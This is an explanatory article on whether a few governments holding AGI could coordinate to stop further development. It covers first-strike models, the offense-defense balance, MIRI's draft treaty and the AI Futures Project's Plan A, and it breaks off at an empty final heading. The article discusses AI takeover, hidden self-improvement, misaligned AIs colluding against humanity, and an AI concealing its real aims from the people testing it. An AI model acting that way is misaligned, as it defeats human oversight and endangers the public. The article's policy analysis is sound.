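# Coordination among a few national AGI powers to prevent further AGI development

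## What a world with a few AGIs is, and what it would mean to stop there

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. No government publicly claims to have such a system. If a few governments each had one, they might agree to stop developing AI further and to keep anyone else from building an AGI. The idea is modeled on nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading even though they were rivals. Supporters hope to avoid a race toward AI more powerful than AGI. Some of them expect the AGIs to help as advisers, since a system that can predict a disaster could warn the leader it works for. Skeptics doubt that rivals could catch each other cheating, or that they would have time to respond if they did.

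### The machines and who commands them

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best human experts in every field. The most feared route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI, which then does that research faster. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) spells out the assumption behind this expectation, which is that an AGI could rework its own processes and scale up its own hardware to a degree no human can. That hardware is compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI.

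Promising to stop at AGI is stranger than promising to stop at some number of warheads, because an AGI, unlike a warhead, can help design its successor. It can do AI research along with nearly everything else, so a government that stops has to keep its own AGI from doing work it would do well. A government could also respect a ceiling on how capable its AGI is and still pull ahead by running many more copies of it. An agreed ceiling on further AI development (a limit; a pause is a limit with a planned end) therefore has to cover compute too.

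The scenario also assumes that the AGIs are order-following, meaning that each reliably does what its controller wants, whatever the controller's aims. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* calls this design personal intent alignment and describes it as an AI whose "goal slot" holds a pointer to someone else's goals. The alternative is an AGI that pursues good values of its own and might refuse a bad order. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that people who learn to build safe AGI will probably build the obedient kind. An agreement among controllers can work in that case because their orders determine what the AGIs do, whereas a treaty among governments would not constrain AGIs that disobey them.

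### One power, a few, or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "singleton" in 2005 for a world with one dominant power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how AGI might produce one. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to get there could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. That project might disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or sabotage every rival project. The note describes these examples as speculative and the outcome as dependent on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts, and how much of it one project can achieve without outside help.

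The opposite extreme from a singleton is a world of many AIs controlled by many different parties. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a diverse network of AI agents, people and hybrids cooperating under shared protocols and norms, and places arrangements run by a few governmental bodies somewhere between the two extremes. Common terms don't clearly distinguish these intermediate arrangements. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Raemon and Dakara define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, whether there are three AGIs or three million. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also contrast unipolar with multipolar outcomes, but they count superintelligent AIs that seek power for themselves rather than governments, which are what arms control would count.

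"Weakly multipolar" here means a world where a few AGIs exist, each controlled by a different power, and no power dominates the rest. The term has no settled meaning in this literature. A holder is a government that already controls an AGI. A newcomer is a state, company or group that has no AGI but might build or steal one.

Such a world can only come about if the second AGI arrives before the first has settled matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this into a small model with three quantities: the lag between the first AGI and the second (LT), the time the first needs to prepare and carry out a crippling attack (AT), and the time the second needs to prepare a defense (DT). Both AGIs take equally long to become able to act, so that stretch cancels out. The model then yields a single winner whenever

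AT < LT + DT.

Because of the lag, the defender starts late and has to prepare faster than the attacker to make up for it. In one worked example, the average lag is 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 and the defense takes 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defense takes 3, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent.

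Nobody knows the real values, and in the model, the AI attacks as soon as it can. A government with an obedient AGI might hold back because it fears nuclear retaliation or because its leaders don't want to rule the world. For governments, then, the inequality is better read as testing whether a decisive attack would be possible. Pressure from other countries could also lead to a world with a few AGIs. Forethought's note suggests that they might threaten to go to war, or to withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, unless the leading country handed over its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

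### Going no further, and keeping others out

Proposals to "stop at a few AGIs" often conflate two aims, limiting the countries that already have AGI and preventing others from acquiring it. A deal can achieve either without the other.

Suppose countries A, B and C each have an AGI and country D does not. The three freeze their systems and open their data centers to each other's inspectors, but they make no arrangement about D. All three keep their word. Two years later, D finishes an AGI. The world now has four AGIs, and D's government never agreed to any limit.

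Suppose instead that A, B and C agree to deny D advanced chips and to share what their spies learn about D's laboratories, without limiting their own research. D never gets an AGI, but the other three keep improving theirs, and the first to reach superintelligence may rule the other two as well as D. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was somewhat similar. It slowed the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the first nuclear powers, but the world's stockpile kept growing into the 1980s.

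A limit binds governments that have signed it, whereas a bar on newcomers falls mostly on countries that have not. The AGI powers therefore have to win those countries' acceptance, perhaps by offering a share of the wealth that AGI creates, or impose the bar through surveillance and force.

Still, each aim is hard to sustain alone. If the holders stop while D advances, D will catch up and then pass them, and few governments would tolerate that for long. Holders who shut D out but keep racing may not remain "a few", because the race can end with one of them dominating the rest. The number of holders also matters because each new one might order its AGI to strike first.

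### How close the present comes

The strongest models today belong to companies, mostly American ones. Chinese companies are some months behind. That gap is a rough proxy for the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, so it matters how analysts estimate it.

The most explicit method uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The index combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. To compare the two countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score on a given day and finds the last time the leading US model scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The time in between is that day's gap. Calculated for every day since 2023, the gap averages seven months and ranges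 from four to 14.

The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops at once. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the gap was about eight months.

Epoch AI's newer figure, from May 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. This is a reasonable proxy for the US-China gap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, though Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has released open ones. At the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, eight points took more than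 five months. When the frontier advances faster, the same difference in ability amounts to fewer months, so a short gap in time can still be a large gap in ability.

Other estimates from 2026 swing widely:

| Date | Source | Estimate of the Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford's AI Index | "effectively closed"; the top US model led by 2.7% |
| April | US government testing center | about eight months, for DeepSeek's newest model |
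| July | The newsletter Interconnects | perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine |
| November | Ahmed, in Tom's Hardware | may grow to as much as nine months |

Business Today (2026) reported the Stanford figure, which compares scores rather than dates, so a lead of a few percent on a test can still represent months of work. The testing center's estimate comes from an Axios article on Kimi K3, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also led Interconnects to shorten its estimate. By late November, expectations for Chinese models had fallen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary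 U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had matched an American one within 93 days but still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index.

Most of these figures fall between three and nine months. All of them describe models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that companies in either country keep private.

The gap would also change if the leader stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider what would happen to it if American companies slowed down without a Chinese deal. They split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If US developers froze their models, the American contribution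 to Chinese progress would run out near the frozen level, while homegrown progress would continue. How quickly China closed the remaining distance would depend on the size of the homegrown part, which a count of months does not measure.

### How a government could take control of a company's AGI

Companies' models would become national AGIs only if governments intervened, and Forethought expects them to. A government starts with far more hard power than any company, can watch what the company does, and can seize control, or threaten to, once the company looks dangerously powerful.

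Officials might begin, without seizing anything, by telling each leading laboratory that their superiors would like to follow its progress and would rather keep the arrangement unofficial. A company has good reason to agree, because the US government could use several laws to restrict its work if it refused. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the government could treat AGI as a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications, and restrict who may have it. It could classify the core research. It could try to use the Defense Production Act to require licenses and oversight. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for bringing an entire technology under state control. With these powers, a government might never need outright nationalization, which is the clumsiest option.

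The US government has already used one of these tools on a leading model. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the flaws this exposed minor and already known. It disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

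The episode is good evidence that a government can switch off a company's best model within hours. It is weaker evidence that a government can decide what the model works on, as the holder of an AGI does. The June order let officials veto who could use the models but gave them no say over the models' tasks. To direct those tasks, officials would need deeper access to the company's staff, computers and model weights.

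The harder problem for a government may be acting in time. The danger of an AGI is hard to prove before someone demonstrates it, and officials may lack the expertise to recognize when a system has become an AGI. A company could also hide its progress or fight in court, although the state would still have power over its staff and buildings. Very fast progress would favor the company, because the government might not understand what had happened until it was too late. And if laboratories in many countries were similarly advanced, one government's control over its own companies would do little to keep the number of AGIs small.

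Government control has drawbacks even when it comes in time. It leaves fewer independent projects, and so fewer chances for a careless developer or a malicious user to do harm. But it also gives whoever runs the state control of the most powerful technology, and it can turn commercial competition into a contest between countries that have long distrusted each other.

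## The argument that a few AGIs may be survivable but many are not

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd argued in an August 2024 post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, that the number of AGIs should be kept small. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that people intend it to have. Herd expects a disaster even if alignment succeeds, because he thinks obedient AGIs will spread until someone orders one to attack first.

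### From obedient AGIs to a first strike

The argument starts from the prediction that the first AGIs will follow orders. People who run AGI projects tend to like power, and they prefer their own values to an average of everyone else's. Obedience also looks easier to engineer than good values, and it lets a controller stop an AGI that misreads an instruction and correct it. Herd hopes this prediction is wrong.

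Whoever has the first AGI could try to stop everyone else from building one, which writers on AI risk call a pivotal act. If AI progressed overnight, the first AGI might be strong enough to do this cleanly. Herd expects slower progress, in which case the AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software, and afterward keep watch for new ones. The sabotage might fail or escalate to a nuclear war. A company's leaders might not dare to try it. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a nuclear war.

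If the first few AGI powers don't prevent further AGI development, more and more parties will get AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement. Any of them can order its AGI to hide, improve itself, develop new weapons and take over. Herd thinks the first to do so will probably win, partly because a surprise attack is easier to carry out than to stop. Most parties may never give the order, but only one has to, and those most likely to give it are people nobody would want to win.

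A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out an apparent contradiction. If the first attacker wins, stopping all other projects can't be very difficult, and if stopping them is difficult, the attacker's victory won't last. One reply was that a successful attack could still be bloody and dangerous, so decent leaders might put it off and leave it to the worst ones. The two claims could also be true at different times, since a move that is too hard for the first AGI may be easy for a much stronger one five years later.

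Two days after posting, Herd added that the danger now seemed so obvious that the first holders would probably try to stop everyone else before AGI spread, even at high risk. In this revised forecast, the early holders' fear of a world with dozens of AGIs could start a war.

### A game with only one round

Herd likens the standoff to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no repetition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who play the game repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because they can expect betrayal to be punished in later rounds. A successful first strike with an AGI would leave nobody able to punish the attacker.

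The label fits only holders who would rather win a war than live in peace. Many governments would prefer peace, and for them a first strike makes sense only if they are afraid enough that someone else is about to attack. That fear can grow with the number of holders. In an example with invented numbers, a government values peace at 100, a successful first strike at 70, and suffering one at 0. If *q* is the chance that some rival strikes, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so the government does better to strike once *q* exceeds 30 percent. If each rival has an independent 5 percent chance of striking, *q* is about 10 percent with two rivals, so the government waits, but about 62 percent with 19, so it strikes despite preferring peace.

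### What the number of holders does to the odds

Herd concludes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that people could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". The nearest precedent is the nuclear standoff among nine countries, which the world has survived so far.

A second invented example shows why both the number and the length of time matter. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance per year of launching a first strike, independently of the others. The chance that *n* holders get through *t* years without a strike is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* × *t* times:

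P(no strike) = 0.99^(*n* × *t*).

| Holders | Chance of no strike in 20 years | Time until a strike is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 23 years |
| 9 | 16% | 8 years |
| 20 | 2% | 3.5 years |

With three AGI holders, the odds of surviving two decades are better than even, but the odds of surviving a century are only about 5 percent. Keeping the number small gives more time but doesn't make the situation safe.

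The holders' risks are not independent, because leaders react to the same crises and to each other. If the risks were perfectly correlated, the world would face a single 1 percent risk each year, and the chance of 20 quiet years would be 82 percent whether there were three holders or 20. But fear of other holders raises the risk as their number grows, as in the example of the peaceful government that attacks. The twentieth holder could also be a far more reckless regime than the third.

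Extra holders might make each one more cautious. Another commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that nuclear deterrence grows with the number of nuclear powers, because an aggressor has to consider how all the others might respond. That is possible, but for 20 holders to be as safe as three, each one's yearly risk would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.15 percent.

The nuclear record suggests that 1 percent per country per year is too high for weapons that invite retaliation. Countries have held nuclear weapons for roughly 500 country-years since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and none has used one in that time. At 1 percent, the chance of going that long without nuclear use would be less than 1 percent. The risk from AGI therefore depends heavily on whether it would remove the fear of retaliation. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent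 AIs could find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare takes the possibility seriously but leaves the question open, since nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. If enough weapons survived a first strike, the attacker would still face retaliation.

### What a few holders might do with the time

Herd hopes that the first people to think through world politics with a superhuman AGI will be frightened into cooperating. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on building AGI, promise to share the benefits broadly, and use their own AGIs to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Such cooperation is easier when few actors hold AGI and their values are similar.

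Herd treats both the moratorium and control by a handful of governments as temporary. While the moratorium held, the holders' obedient AGIs would work out how to build a superintelligence with good values, and the holders would then let it act on its own, before someone ruthless got control. The argument therefore supports keeping newcomers out more clearly than it supports stopping at AGI for good. The handful of systems that Herd thinks might be survivable are also superintelligences, not systems held at the level of AGI. If a limit at that level held, the situation would be less dangerous, since much of the first striker's advantage comes from hidden self-improvement.

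The other hope is that the AGIs will devise better ways to cooperate than people have. Herd found none of the suggestions in the comments workable. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions one candidate from the researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues, AI programs that can read each other's code. A program that could verify how another would respond to an offer might cooperate where two suspicious people would not. But governments would have to show each other the code, and they would be especially reluctant to do that for military AI.

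By March 2025, Herd was somewhat less pessimistic. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* calls government control "far from an obviously losing scenario", mainly because it could keep AGI from spreading. The United States and China might even keep cooperating in the long term, since sharing costs little when wealth is growing very fast. Herd cautions that this is not optimism. With only a few AGIs, each would be more valuable to seize, and someone who seized one might be impossible to dislodge.

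A government's yearly chance of striking depends partly on the chance that a worse leader takes it over, which a count of AGI holders leaves out. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* notes that a democracy in charge of an AGI "only needs to fail once", since a self-appointed ruler could use the AGI to stay in power permanently.

### When attack beats defense

Everything so far depends on how likely the first strike is to win. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, sets out the conditions under which it would be necessary to stop other AGIs in advance. There has to be some form of conflict that a party can prepare for cheaply or quietly. In that form of conflict, either attack has to be easier than defense, or intelligence has to count for more than material resources. As a formula:

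(attack beats defense OR intelligence beats resources) AND preparation is cheap or quiet.

To show what it means for intelligence to beat resources, Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one scoring 100 on some scale of smartness and the other 150, and asks how many extra drones the weaker AI would need to win. If a modest number would be enough, a coalition of less advanced countries could hold off a leader, but if no realistic number would, even a small lead in AI might be decisive.

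Nuclear weapons strongly favor the attacker, but building them takes scarce uranium and a complicated industrial process, which has made it possible to limit the number of nuclear powers to about nine. An equally destructive weapon that was cheap to make in secret could not be controlled this way. Tyre sees little to do about such a weapon except prevent anyone from developing it.

Tyre expects the conditions to hold, mainly because the attacker chooses where to fight and needs only one weak front, so defenders must be strong everywhere. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain and that domain is enough for a takeover. It adds that defenders usually have to obey the law, whereas an attacker can steal money and computing power. But defenders have legal resources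 and the help of the authorities, and a government has more legal freedom than a company. The Observatory is uncertain about the overall balance.

History gives some reason to doubt that one weak front is enough for an attacker to win. A reader told Tyre that Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still did not overwhelm it. German submarines had a large advantage over Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. Tyre answers that most aggressors want to conquer a country, not annihilate it, and that hopelessly one-sided wars seldom last long enough to be remembered, but is unsure about this. The submarine case narrows the dispute to whether an advantage in one domain can decide the whole war.

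Even a balance that favors defenders might not last. Tyre expects each new generation of research AIs to open up new technologies within months, and any of them could shift the advantage back to the attacker. A limit on AI development could help most with this problem. AGIs held at a fixed level would still invent things, but governments would not face smarter inventors every few months, so defenders would have more time to catch up.

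Steve Byrnes, another safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about the weakness of defense in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Herd describes that essay's scenario as one in which AGIs that nobody controls attack before societies have strengthened their networks, chiefly by provoking a nuclear war. Herd considers this scenario less likely, because alignment will probably work well enough and the first people to control AGIs will want to avoid an apocalyptic attack.

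### Could defenders keep up?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks those with weaker AIs could defend themselves against the strongest one, as long as they do not fall far behind. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticizes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligence wipes out humanity in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power in the story while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

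Buterin guesses, for instance, that cleaner air could cut transmission of infectious disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. In computer security, developers could use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws before releasing their software. Buterin does not promise that defenders would win completely, but a defense that would probably spoil part of an attack might deter it, particularly if the attacker already had a strong position to lose.

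Buterin names three preconditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that people see no need to defend themselves. A world of several governments with their own AGIs fits these conditions better than the scenario Buterin was criticizing, since each government would presumably run its own security.

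Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) argued that a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to overcome during very fast progress. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but expected that making an AI trustworthy would take a company longer than that. In Kokotajlo's example, France would have to resist hackers and also beat an army of robots built by the world's largest economies. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thought a six-month gap was manageable because an attacker would need years to build that much physical equipment.

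Most estimates put China three to nine months behind the United States, so this disagreement applies to the current gap. Davidson's point is stronger for attacks that need factories and armies than for software attacks, which require building little. A limit on AI development would help defenders against both kinds of attack if it kept the gap from widening.

Having the technology for a good defense does not mean that anyone will install it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to large investments in preventing the next disaster. In a July 2025 comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd objected that such defenses may work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can plan and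 invent far better than people. Herd expects the defenses to provide months to years of extra time, and thinks the only lasting solution is probably either to prevent the spread of AGI or for someone benevolent to take over. If Herd is right, holding AI at the level of AGI would also keep the defenses working for longer.

### The case for many AGIs

Buterin's argument can also be used against limiting AGI to a few holders. If defense fails mainly when one party gets far ahead, then spreading the technology makes everyone safer, and Buterin calls for enough diffusion to maintain a balance of power. A few holders of nearly equal strength would partly address both Herd's concern about how many parties could attack and Buterin's concern about how far the strongest is ahead of the rest. They would not fully satisfy Buterin, because he considers actors close to the military the main source of risk,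 and governments would be most eager to exempt military programs from a treaty.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralized AI, makes a broader case in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. If one organization controlled all AGI, ambitious people would fight over it, and the most ruthless might win. No one outside the organization would check its mistakes, and it would probably test its AI for deception less thoroughly than a whole ecosystem of developers and users could. Other nuclear powers might attack just because they thought a takeover was coming. A reader added that people too weak to defeat a dangerous superintelligence on their own might still decide the outcome by siding with a better one.

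These are mostly arguments against a single AGI power, and they bear less on whether five would be worse than 50. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims only that researchers have neglected the possibility of a world with many AGIs, not that such a world would be safer or more likely, and it lists constant takeover attempts among the risks. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that coalitions of AIs could hold back a would-be ruler, as alliances of states have done, but that competition among many AIs could gradually erode the values people care about.

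Harmful coalitions can also form. Lukas Finnveden argued in the debate over Buterin's essay that several AIs with bad goals could join forces against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that people could offer one of them a better deal to inform on the others. Such a plot is less of a worry if the AGIs follow orders, but the governments giving the orders can conspire too. For example, two of three governments with AGI might decide to disarm the third.

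A defensive coalition works only if its members notice an attack while they can still respond. Herd suggests that a loose coalition of AGI holders could watch the whole world for new projects, and hopes that encryption could protect ordinary people's privacy, but doesn't know whether it can. The holders would also have to watch each other. Each pair would need some way to tell a secret weapons program from ordinary research, and the number of pairs rises from three with three holders to 190 with 20. More holders would bring more potential allies against an attacker, but also many more places where an attack could begin unseen.

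## The position that the United States and China should sign a verified limit

If only two countries hold AGI, each has only one other to monitor. The most detailed proposals for limiting AI begin with the United States and China, which together have enough influence over the chip trade to bring in or hold back most other countries. The proposals agree on little else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI and keep it stopped, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the two countries to develop AI slowly past AGI, with inspectors in each other's data centers, and to pause when it reaches the level of the best human experts.

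### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's draft agreement. They start from the view that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies stopping. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover the whole world, although the United States and China would lead it.

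The draft prohibits new training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Some models that were already public in 2025 took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones on the same scale.

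To enforce the thresholds, governments would need to know where AI chips are. Owners would have to declare theirs, and intelligence agencies and police would look for the rest through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Large groups of chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, which is fast for an H100 in practice, the cluster would take about a week to complete a training run large enough to require approval and about two years to complete one of the prohibited size.

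A cap on computation would soon become ineffective if algorithms kept improving. The computation needed to train an AI of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce an AI as capable as one from the largest run the draft allows today. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by about as much as two ordinary years of research would.

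The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work. Officials could interview these people and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors could check that the permitted training runs used only approved methods. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

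An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries with leverage over AI could join later, but the draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a government or company was found working toward superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

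Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI and might reveal secrets to foreign inspectors.

The draft would come too late for governments that already have AGIs. It is meant to take effect before any AI can automate AI research, and its main controls apply to training rather than to the use of finished models. According to the proposal, once a dangerous AI exists, an agreement would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive inspections. Without such controls, a government could stay under every training threshold while running millions of copies of its AGI to look for better algorithms. This would be hard to detect through the draft's checks on research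 because they rely heavily on watching and questioning human researchers.

### A ceiling that both countries raise together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) allows for AI of that strength. Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published it in July as a year-by-year story and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

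Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, explains why China might agree. China's leaders would share the American fear of losing control of AI, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. Since neither side trusts the other, the deal has to be worth signing even for a government that expects its rival to cheat whenever it can.

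Under the proposal, the two governments would first control the supply of chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and they would post auditors in the factories. They would also trace the chips already sold and, by the proposal's estimate, find about 98.5 percent of them.

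All of these chips then go to data centers that the other country can inspect. Kokotajlo described two kinds of data center to Lawfare. One kind runs finished models for customers, whose conversations stay as private as they are now. Slow connections between its chips make it very inefficient for training. The other kind is for research and training, and its operators publish logs of everything that happens there, so anyone can see how companies train their models and what values they try to give them. Publication also helps other companies and countries catch up, which the authors want because they fear that one company or government will control all the strongest AIs.

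In the early 2030s, the United States and China start to raise their shared limit on AI capabilities together. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell the models. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centers on their own territory and a share of the wealth.

The ceiling stops rising around 2035, when AIs are as good as top human experts in nearly every profession. These AIs then work on alignment in guarded data centers, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them for suspicious behavior. At this stage, safety depends more on containment than on trust. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this containment would not hold a superintelligence, so the parties wait before building one.

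Under the plan, governments give AIs the final say over a few critical powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Human leaders continue to decide ordinary policy. Development toward superintelligence then restarts. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

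The plan also includes a fail-safe called mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the data centers that the other has built since signing. So that neither side has to bomb a nuclear power's territory, the United States might build its new centers in Mongolia and China might build in Canada. The chips might also need regular permission from the rival to keep running.

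The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, and defends the plan only as better than the alternatives. In the story, nothing important happens until China signs, but Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that the United States should probably introduce serious rules at home first and then invite China to match them. That would bring the plan closer to MIRI's staged start.

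### What each side would keep

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI development stops | Before AGI | At the level of top human experts, around 2035 |
| AI in use during the limit | Existing models and narrow systems | Vast numbers of expert-level AIs |
| Research on algorithms | Banned if it leads toward superintelligence | Public, with bans on methods that governments consider dangerous |
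| End of the limit | No date, possibly after decades | Around 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

These differences come largely from a disagreement about whether early AGIs can help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can, because weak AGIs may not solve the problem quickly and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Early AGIs might also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get useful work out of machines they could not trust.

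Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, but that a few years might be enough with a billion honest, expert-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people. Much depends on whether the AIs are honest. Plan A gives people time to test for this, but Kokotajlo warns that a clever AI might hide its real aims until it no longer had to. MIRI's draft avoids this risk but leaves human researchers a harder job. Plan A includes that approach in its list of options as Plan S, for "shut it all down", and a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement says it might even be better than Plan A.

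The AIs that Plan A permits would transform the economy. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Such growth could destroy the balance between the parties. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, so the ratio of the American economy to China's rises ninefold in ten years. The parties to Plan A therefore have to limit economic growth too. They cap it at one doubling a year and confine the fastest growth to zones that all of them can monitor. A government that accepted a limit on AI because it sounded less drastic than MIRI's ban would end up sharing control of much of its industry.

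MIRI's draft aims for a world with no AGI holders, and Plan A deliberately lets more companies and countries reach the frontier, so neither would create a stable world of a few holders. Herd argues for keeping the number small because one holder might secretly improve its AGI and attack. Plan A instead tries to remove the secrecy, and its inspections would become more important with each new holder.

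Some readers of the announcement found this openness reckless. One argued that public research would probably turn up an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted to make it a crime to spread advanced knowledge about AI. Someone on the project's side replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that Plan A already slows work on algorithms. Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the secret version. Secrecy would keep a dangerous algorithm from newcomers, but if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery, and either could use it without telling the other.

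### How the limit ends

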